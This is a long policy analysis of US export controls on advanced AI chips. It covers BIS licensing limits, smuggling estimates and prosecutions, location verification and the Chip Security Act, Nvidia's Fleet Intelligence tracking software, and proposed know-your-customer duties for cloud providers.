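The 758 H100s would fill 95 eight-chip servers and draw about one megawatt before cooling. BIS guidance from May 2025 had directed exporters to look out for data centres above ten megawatts, so the new limit covers much smaller operations. The limit is also less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer per year without a licence.

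The limit is low compared with what the leading developers use. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act places extra duties on a model's developer. A Chinese company that stayed below the limit could still train smaller models, or run existing ones for many customers. It could perhaps also rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres. If it joined them for one training run, BIS might treat the sites as linked, but the operators might not know about each other.

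### Five countries and a list of designers

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will be passed on. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing each product, its TPP, the quantity and the parties involved. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so this exemption probably spares BIS many applications.

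BIS has put pressure on governments as well as firms. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists import restrictions and stricter licensing among the possible consequences for a country that tolerates evasion. BIS can also loosen its rules for friendly governments. In July 2026 it agreed to let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there receive AI chips without licences, citing the country's defence partnership with the United States and its investment commitments.

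A separate part of the rule covers chip factories, because a Chinese company could design its own AI chip and have a foreign foundry make it, perhaps under a misleading description. BIS therefore presumes that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips. Foundries and packaging companies could previously overcome this presumption by verifying the transistor count. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS has removed this route for designers from China, the five newly licensed countries and some others. Those designers now generally need to be "approved" or "authorized". If a designer is neither, the foundry must get a licence to ship their restricted chips to any country.

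This provision fits the theory best because TSMC makes most of the chips concerned and can check a designer's name against a list. It burdens legitimate firms that aren't on the list. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

The data-centre provision fits much less well. BIS still needs somebody to judge thousands of cloud customers, and it has given that job to suppliers who earn money from the sale. The presumption works well when a data-centre operator discloses nothing, but it doesn't help when the operator submits a complete set of false records, because an official then has to notice that they are false.

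The legal basis is uncertain too. BIS advised companies in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS now maintains that a 2023 control has always covered chips for a foreign data centre if a restricted company is the main remote user, and it tells firms that broke this control to report themselves. WilmerHale says BIS had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, which Congress has not passed. If a court found that BIS had exceeded its powers, it could strike down a clear numerical rule as easily as a vague standard.

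### Smuggling and penalties

Nobody knows exactly how many restricted chips reach China. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third, and possibly most, of China's AI compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

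C4ADS, a research group funded mostly by the US government, counts only chips that documents name. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In an earlier search of several years of government records, it had found another $6.48 million of purchases. It also traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India, Malaysia and other countries between 2022 and 2025. The total is about $21.6 million, or roughly 700 chips at the average price of the 56 chips.

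That is a tiny fraction of the think tank's estimate, but the two figures are compatible because the C4ADS count is a minimum. C4ADS attributes more of the trade to shell companies that hide the real buyer, and acknowledges that the true total could be far higher than its documents show. The larger estimates depend on assumptions about what the documents leave out, so a government can't reliably use them to tell whether a new rule has reduced smuggling.

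Prosecutors have won some cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Participants had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. A TPP limit does little to stop falsely labelled chips unless someone inspects the shipment. On the day of the Justice Department's announcement, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

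BIS has collected much larger sums from established manufacturers. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for sending machines through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. That was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allowed. Bosch, the German engineering company, agreed to pay $36 million in June over sensors and software for Huawei, after reporting its own violations. Neither case concerned AI chips, but both support the argument for concentrating on big suppliers, which keep records and can pay. Enforcement was slow, however, as Applied Materials had made its illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022.

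### The Megaspeed investigation

An investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, has also taken years. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 and sought Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed an executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list the same month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation.

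The two departments published this account on 17 November 2026. Two days earlier, Senator Maria Cantwell had accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings from national security officials. The departments pledged to act against any criminal conduct.

Supporters of supplier-based control can point out that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the request for its records, long before the government finished its work. But the case also shows the risk of relying on a supplier's judgement. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, for eleven days, after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, and Nvidia began an independent investigation into the national security concerns. A conflict of interest at the top of a company matters a good deal when that company provides most of the world's AI chips.

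### Putting the limits into law

Officials can suspend a simple rule as quickly as they can apply it. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by companies on the list. This would have spared exporters many arguments about subsidiaries. Less than two months later, BIS suspended the change for a year because of trade negotiations with China, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) recounts.

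Congress could make such reversals harder by writing limits into law. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that in early December 2026 its leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act to the annual defence bill, though Congress had not yet passed the bill.

The AI Overwatch Act would prohibit sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The version a House committee approved in January set two performance limits. Exporters would need a licence to sell chips above the lower limit and could not sell chips above the higher limit to countries of concern, and Congress could block a licence by joint resolution (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*). The bill would also restrict remote access by Chinese AI companies, which might settle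 some of the doubts about BIS's authority.

Under the Match Act, which covers chipmaking tools, American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then apply US controls to foreign toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. These companies would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China, which an earlier version of the act would have banned outright. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, so the act would apply controls where the supply chain has the fewest suppliers. Allied companies would also bear much of the cost. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

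A third measure in the package, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track exported chips.

Fixed limits in law would protect the controls from officials who want to loosen them, but would also make it harder to respond when a company designs another chip like the H20. BIS took twelve months to respond to the A800 and about eighteen to respond to the H20, even though it didn't need approval from Congress. A sensible law would let the agency tighten a limit by itself but require a vote in Congress to relax one.

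### Delay and lost sales

A numerical limit saves officials time only if it decides whether a licence is granted. BIS generally refuses to license the most powerful chips for China, which takes little thought. But BIS will judge applications for data centres and for the five newly licensed countries case by case, and its licensing staff already struggle to keep up. A congressional veto could add another delay. Representative Darrell Issa, who voted neither for nor against the AI Overwatch Act in committee, suggested that Congress should review applications at the start of the process to avoid holding up production.

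BIS could shorten the queue by requiring monthly reports instead of licences for more companies, as it already does for American buyers. But some of those companies would receive chips they shouldn't have, and BIS can correct a wrong refusal far more easily than a wrong approval. This favours fairly strict limits, but only if BIS handles honest applications within weeks.

The cost to Nvidia looks bearable. It earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, under 5% of its average quarterly revenue in fiscal 2026. Lifting the American limits might not bring back all the lost business, because the Chinese authorities have also blocked purchases of the H200, partly to protect domestic chipmakers.

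The more serious objection is that controls encourage China to develop its own chips and achieve little in the meantime. Nvidia says China already has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications. But *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, a Bloomberg review of procurement records carried by The Straits Times, reports that at least seven universities that support China's armed forces and defence industry were seeking access to H200s. Those universities evidently did not regard domestic chips as a complete substitute, although the review found no sign that they wanted large numbers and could not establish whether any had gained access.

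## The case for building checks into the chips

Regulators can use a numerical limit to decide which chips need a licence, but they need another way to find out where those chips are a year later. In 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied mostly on twelve officers abroad for this. Supporters of hardware checks want the chips to do part of the officers' work. Recent AI chips already hold a secret key that identifies them, so suitable software could verify each chip's approximate location many times a day. Later designs might report what they are running, or stop working when a licence lapses.

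Built-in checks would help an understaffed agency mainly by showing it where to look. Knowing this made inspections much more effective in Gujarat. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that location checks would let officials send their few investigators to the suspicious cases. The checks would also move some of the work to firms. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, defends an approach in which companies choose the method and are mainly responsible for showing where their chips are.

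The proposals vary widely in readiness. Ansari rated 20 of them based on the published literature, without testing any hardware. A "near-term" rating means the mechanism needs engineering work but no basic research.

| Mechanism | What it does | Ansari's rating | New chips needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Confirms that a chip is present | Deployable now | No |
| Register of chips | Records who should have each chip, and where | Near-term | No |
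| Location check by signal delay | Puts a chip within some distance of a server | Near-term in software | Not for recent models |
| Signed report of a chip's work | Proves facts about what ran on it | Needs research and development | Probably, for large clusters |
| Built-in meter | Counts the operations a chip performs | Needs research and development | Yes, for a secure version |
| Licence that a chip must renew | Slows or stops an unlicensed chip | Needs research and development | Yes, for a secure version |

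### A register and 59 random checks

A register would give every advanced chip a number and record its owner and location from the factory until it is scrapped. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so the numbering could begin at a few sites. Owners would have to report each sale or move. Without site visits, though, nobody could check that the register was accurate.

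Inspectors don't have to count everything. Suppose 5% of the registered chips are missing. A chip drawn by lottery is in its place with probability 0.95, so the probability that 59 such chips are all in place is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

and 59 checks will therefore find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The number hardly changes with the size of the register, whether it holds ten thousand chips or ten million. BIS's officers abroad made about 135 checks each in 2025, so 59 is less than half a year's work for one of them, if the chips aren't too scattered.

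Detecting smaller leaks takes larger samples. If 1% of the chips are missing, reaching the same confidence takes 299 checks, and at 0.5% it takes 598. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases had found diversion of less than 0.5% (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

The calculation assumes that the register is complete and that owners can't tell in advance which chips an inspector will pick. It also applies to the register as a whole, not to each buyer. Smugglers often work through a shell company that loses its entire stock and disappears, so checking one chip at each of 59 buyers is probably more useful than checking 59 chips at one buyer. Inspectors should confirm each chip's identity electronically from the chip itself, because the participants in the Hao Global case had changed the labels.

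Random checks will probably catch fewer of the worst offenders than visits to sites that inspectors choose, so BIS needs leads to catch smugglers. Random checks are still worthwhile because they help BIS measure how large the problem is, and because no owner can be sure of avoiding one.

### Trackers in the packaging

Investigators already get some leads by hiding tracking devices in shipments. American authorities do this only with selected shipments they already suspect, according to a Reuters report that iTnews carried in August 2025. People in the supply chain described trackers in the packaging of Dell and Super Micro servers, and in one 2024 case inside the servers themselves. Agents sometimes act on administrative approval and sometimes on a judge's warrant, which makes the results easier to use in a criminal trial. The technique dates back to at least 1985, when the US Customs Service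 put a tracker in a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment.

A tracker needs no cooperation from the chipmaker and can produce evidence against named people. But an agent has to suspect a shipment before planting a tracker in it, and the tracker reveals little once the buyer has unpacked the goods. Smugglers also know about trackers, and two resellers in China told Reuters that they routinely search for them.

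### Measuring distance by delay

Delay-based location verification could cover every recent chip with a network connection. GPS is a poor alternative because its signals often can't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

The method needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The server then stops the clock and checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip answered. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply beforehand.

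The time gives an upper limit on the distance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Over fibre, a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A chip in Guangzhou, in southern China, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out Guangzhou.

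Cables bend, network equipment adds delay and signing takes time. Each extra millisecond makes the chip look up to 100 km further away than it is. A slow reply therefore leaves open the possibility that someone has moved the chip, but doesn't prove it. This matters most near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark server in the city within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was not across the border. A data centre that follows the rules might miss that limit when its network is slow.

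The cost depends largely on how many nearby servers the system needs. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Ansari reports that this assumed several dozen landmark servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even the later estimate is small beside the $151.9 million that BIS wants for new agents and overseas officers.

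Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s in servers rented from Google. Alphabet, Google's parent, reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Neither case shows how the method would perform against a determined smuggler. Every check of this kind is weaker against someone who has physical possession of the chip, so Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals and cameras do, rather than hardware that nobody can defeat.

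The fullest recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and preferred delay checks backed by physical inspections of suspicious cases. It expects this system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but warns that the system has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

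False alarms could be one of these shortcomings. Suppose a million exported chips report every week and one in a thousand reports fails for an innocent reason. BIS would get a thousand false alerts a week, when it managed 1,840 checks in all of 2025. The software would have to retry failed reports and group them by site before anyone travelled to inspect the chips.

### Signed reports, meters and licences

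Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is doing. To check that, engineers would build on the trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. A developer could use it to prove that a training run stayed below a legal threshold, or that a particular safety test took place, without handing over the model. Regulators could then verify the compute figures that firms now report themselves.

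The H100 contains such an environment, but Ansari notes that it covers work on a single chip, whereas a large training run uses thousands. The H100 also has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and they would offer little protection against a firm that wanted to cheat. Chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. If a government started today, it could rely on the meter from some point between 2032 and 2034.

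Renewable licences are the most forceful idea on the list. In one scheme, a chip runs at 1% of its normal performance once its licence expires. In another, thousands of small security blocks across the chip each control a piece of essential circuitry and need regular authorisation. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The blocks would take up little space, but nobody has built a working prototype of such a meter or switch.

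A licence of this kind would make a wrong approval easier to correct, because the agency could let the licence lapse. But a fault in the renewal system could stop thousands of honest customers' machines at once, and few governments would want their hospitals or armed forces to depend on a foreign agency to renew their licences. Ansari calls remote disablement politically speculative for this reason.

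In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, was planning a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Only the tracking went into the Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors. He now plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

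### What the Chip Security Act would require

The act is much milder than that. Eastland reported in December 2026 that it was going into the annual defence bill with minimal changes, but Congress had not yet released the final wording. The latest published text is from June, when Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) offered the act as an addition to that bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

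Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that goes abroad. The term covers four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for, provided the American company keeps them under its continuous control;
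- delay-based location checks through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could require different mechanisms for different firms and regions, which makes sense because a data centre with no outside network connection can't reply to a landmark server. It could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information.

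Much of this is optional. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal background, points out that the register is allowed but not required, and that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. Both criticisms are sound, because the inspection calculations depend on having a complete list to sample from, and an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Rehman also notes that the original bill of May 2025 set a deadline of 180 days instead of a year.

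The June text is also weaker in other ways than the version a House committee approved in March. The March bill would have required Commerce to make firms report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June text, the rule "may include" this reporting requirement. Without it, a firm could check its chips' locations accurately and not share the results. Commerce could also waive the whole requirement if foreign competitors without such checks were gaining ground, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

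The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version of the bill would add work for ten full-time employees at BIS and cost the agency $12 million between 2026 and 2031. Ten is few compared with the 448 new posts BIS has requested, which supports the claim that hardware checks reduce the need for staff. The estimate covers writing rules, handling licences and finding unlicensed exporters, but it makes no separate allowance for investigating alerts. It also leaves out what the mechanisms would cost exporters, because conditions attached to a licence don't legally count as a mandate on business.

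### What Nvidia already has

Nvidia launched its own location tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, mainly to help customers manage their data centres. As NVIDIA (2026) explains, the customer installs a small open-source program on each server to send data such as temperature, power use and faults to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service can also list a customer's chips and check that nobody has altered their firmware, but it can't switch a chip off. It estimates the chips' locations partly from network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

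At first, customers could decline to use Nvidia's monitoring software. Jacobs therefore concluded, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling. Nvidia has since made the software harder to refuse. In November 2026 it reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November it said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, so that it could confirm the identity and location of their hardware when BIS inspects them.

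TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. The company has announced no penalties. It also hasn't given a starting date or explained how it will verify location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia says tens of millions of its GPUs are in service in approved countries, so the software probably covers about 1% of them or less.

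### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing and the company has not confirmed the account (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign customers makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for approximate location.

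The security argument is better. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the American government and its allies use the same chips as everyone else. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where sensitive computers are, or use it to break in and disable them. A recent discovery gives some support to both sides. In October 2026 an Israeli security firm, Lava, identified 32 banned B300 chips inside the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, though it couldn't tell where in the network they were. Lava found them through an Nvidia monitoring tool that outsiders can often reach and that doesn't always require a password. Monitoring software therefore helped reveal smuggled chips, but when poorly secured it could expose anyone's.

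Supporters reply that a delay check uses identification features already present in the chips, and does not reveal a chip's exact position or the customer's data. The act would not apply to chips inside the United States, and Commerce would have to prioritise reducing security risks when it considered stronger mechanisms. This answers much but not all of the objection, because firms may well ship the same firmware everywhere, including in the United States.

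Nvidia's slogan on the subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the act explicitly forbids such things. That overstates the June text, under which nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch or hardware changes. This is not a ban, and the same clause preserves Commerce's other powers.

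Customers may overlook this distinction. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over what it called "serious security issues", after hearing that the company's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claim, and fears that distrust among overseas customers will cost it market share. Transformer wrote in 2025 that tracking could make Chinese suppliers such as Huawei a more viable option, though they were still far behind their American rivals in quality and scale. But Nvidia has made the software compulsory, so it seems to think its foreign cloud customers will now accept tracking. A renewable licence would be much harder for them to accept.

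The industry's objection that the checks would be too burdensome is partly out of date. In 2025 critics said that 180 days was unrealistic because a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. The June text allows a year and rules out any duty to alter the hardware for location checks. Smuggling also involves large numbers of chips, though Nvidia calls it "a drop in the bucket". Half of one percent of 20 million chips is 100,000, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that puts the number reaching China in two years at more than 450,000.

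Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the objection that supporters have most trouble answering, which is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can show that a server has not left the country, but they don't help enforce the November 2026 limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, because that requires knowing who the customers are.

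### Who runs the system

An agency that can't fill its overseas posts may not be able to run a worldwide network of landmark servers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers and receive the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. A single body would also be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. CSET would first let firms try different methods, and BIS could then choose the best. That is reasonable for a capable regulator, but a weak one might find it harder to compare five systems than to supervise one, and could end up letting each firm keep the one it had picked.

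Nvidia could start sooner than any contractor because it already has the software and the customers. But it would be reporting on its own customers, and would learn a great deal about their operations. Tying enrolment to preferred supply also gives it more power over companies that already depend on it. A regulator that relied on Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would still need another system for chips from AMD, Google and Huawei.

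The Megaspeed case shows the problem with relying on the seller's word. In the autumn of 2026, Jensen Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with the company by saying that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the count may be right, but the investigators could not simply trust a count from a company that had sold the chips.

Whoever ran the servers, the regulator would still depend partly on the manufacturer, which puts the secret keys into the chips and vouches for them. Once the manufacturer publishes the matching public keys, anyone can check a signed reply. But the regulator has to trust the server that timed the reply, because the delay can't be rechecked afterwards. If BIS can remove only one part of the system from Nvidia's control, it should be the landmark servers.

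## The case for making cloud companies and insiders report

A location check can show that a chip is in Singapore, but not who is renting it. The cloud company that operates the chip usually knows, because it has a contract, payment records and a log of the hours used. Its employees may know even more. Supporters of compulsory reporting think a government with few inspectors should get the facts from cloud companies and their employees instead of trying to uncover them itself. Under their proposals, cloud companies would have to check their large customers and report some of them, and employees who exposed a violation would receive part of the fine.

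Reports from cloud companies and insiders would help a weak regulator learn what firms do and detect breaches. But officials would still have to read the reports and act on them, and experience with bank reporting suggests that reading them can take a lot of work.

### When a gatekeeper will do its duty

A gatekeeper is a private party that can prevent a breach by refusing its service, as a bank does when it closes a money launderer's account. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such parties liable for misconduct that other people commit. He set four conditions:

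- the misconduct is serious, and the penalties a state can realistically impose on the wrongdoer don't deter it;
- gatekeepers don't have enough reason of their own to stop it;
- they can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else offers the same service;
- the law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Penalties alone do little to deter chip smugglers, because a shell company can close before anyone fines it. Cloud companies earn money from suspicious customers, so they have little reason of their own to refuse them. The cost of detection looks reasonable because the companies' billing systems already hold much of the necessary data.

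The weak point of this approach is that cloud companies may be unreliable gatekeepers. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a customer refused by all five has far fewer options, but smaller cloud companies in Southeast Asia compete for this business. A company required to report may also be a suspect, as with Megaspeed, a data-centre company and Nvidia customer under investigation for diverting chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

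Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) points out that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if, together with penalties on the wrongdoers, it deters misconduct at a lower cost than the alternatives. Lawmakers can rarely show this. This general objection carries less weight for chips than for ordinary corporate fraud, because American courts largely cannot reach a developer in Shenzhen but may be able to reach the cloud company it rents from.

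### Four roles for a cloud company

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for "compute providers", meaning any firm that supplies large amounts of computing power, even if only to itself.

As securers, cloud providers protect the AI models on their machines from theft and attack. They already do much of this because their customers expect it. As record keepers, they store high-level data on how much computing power each customer used, so that investigators can trace an incident to a customer. As verifiers, they confirm each customer's identity and check that its activity matches what it declared. As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers that break the rules. Airlines do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

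Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate duty from keeping records. In many cases, a provider would release its records only in response to a warrant or another legal demand, but regulators might require an automatic report for a very large training run.

This division suits a regulator with few staff. Records cost little to keep, and an investigator can test them later against payments and power use. Cutting off a customer is much more serious, and the provider may have commercial reasons to do it or avoid it. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms that police other firms as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that a poorly designed system gives those firms broad, unaccountable power. A government that can't supervise its cloud companies closely should probably begin with record-keeping, and require them to refuse customers only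 under fixed rules.

### Checking a large rental

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 H100 chips from a cloud company in Malaysia for a year. In a know-your-customer check, the cloud company would establish who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the chips.

The cloud company first confirms that the customer exists, using its registration papers, the names of its directors and a bank account in its own name. It then traces who owns the customer. A customer in Singapore, for example, might belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a firm based in Shenzhen. Many countries don't publish the real owners of companies, so the cloud company may have to rely on the customer's own documents for the facts the customer has most reason to lie about.

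Next comes the amount of compute. The rental adds up to

1,000 × 15,832 = 15.8 million TPP

which is above the US limit of 12 million for companies with a Chinese parent. If the customer rented 600 chips from each of two providers instead, each would see only 9.5 million, and only somebody who had both sets of records would be likely to notice.

If a customer says it will use the chips to run a chatbot for online shops, the cloud company can compare this with how the chips are actually used. Training a large model tends to keep all the chips busy together for weeks, whereas demand for a chatbot rises and falls during the day. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies can probably tell the two apart, and measure the compute involved, mostly from data they already have. They would need access to the customer's code and data to find out what data it trained on or whether it ran a particular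 safety test.

The cloud company then reports the Shenzhen parent and the size of the rental, and refuses to provide the chips unless BIS grants a licence. Timing matters because 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days. If the provider discovered the Chinese parent on day 300 and closed the account, the customer could already have copied the finished model.

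### American attempts to require these checks

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule on "infrastructure as a service", the industry's name for renting out raw computing power. The rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* (2024). Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) adds that providers would have had to certify compliance every year. The Commerce Secretary could have granted exemptions or placed conditions on customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on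 IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

The proposed rule covered far more than AI. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that it would also have applied to proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers. The AI policy database AGORA still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then the new administration had revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI provisions, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since.

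The House of Representatives took a different approach in the Remote Access Security Act, which it passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled chips and punish violations, as it does for exports. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) warns that it could disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies have built over nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. Senators from both parties sponsor a companion bill, but WilmerHale noted in November that the act had not become law. Eastland's article on this month's deal on the annual defence bill, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, names three other export measures but not this one. If the Senate hasn't acted by the time a new Congress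 takes office on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

The AI Overwatch Act in the defence deal may preserve part of the idea. The White House added provisions aimed at Chinese use of American chips through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the revised version would permanently ban remote access to the most advanced chips. Cloud companies could hardly comply without checking their customers.

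BIS has introduced customer checks through its hardware rules. Since January 2026, anyone seeking a licence to sell H200-class chips to China has had to describe the buyer's customer checks. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must also list any intended remote users with headquarters or parent companies in China, Belarus and six other countries or territories. The November 2026 rule went further by making suppliers presume the worst when a data centre won't provide its customer information.

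Unlike these rules, the 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia without a licence might therefore try to rent them in Virginia instead, where cloud companies have no general duty under the export rules to ask who a customer's parent company is.

### What happened when banks had to report

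American banks and other financial firms must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. They filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal 2023, more than 12,000 a day.

Many of these reports are defensive. A bank risks a large fine if it misses a criminal and almost nothing if it reports an innocent customer, so its staff report when in doubt. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 model that raising the fines can make this worse, because banks report so much that investigators can no longer tell which payments matter. He suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

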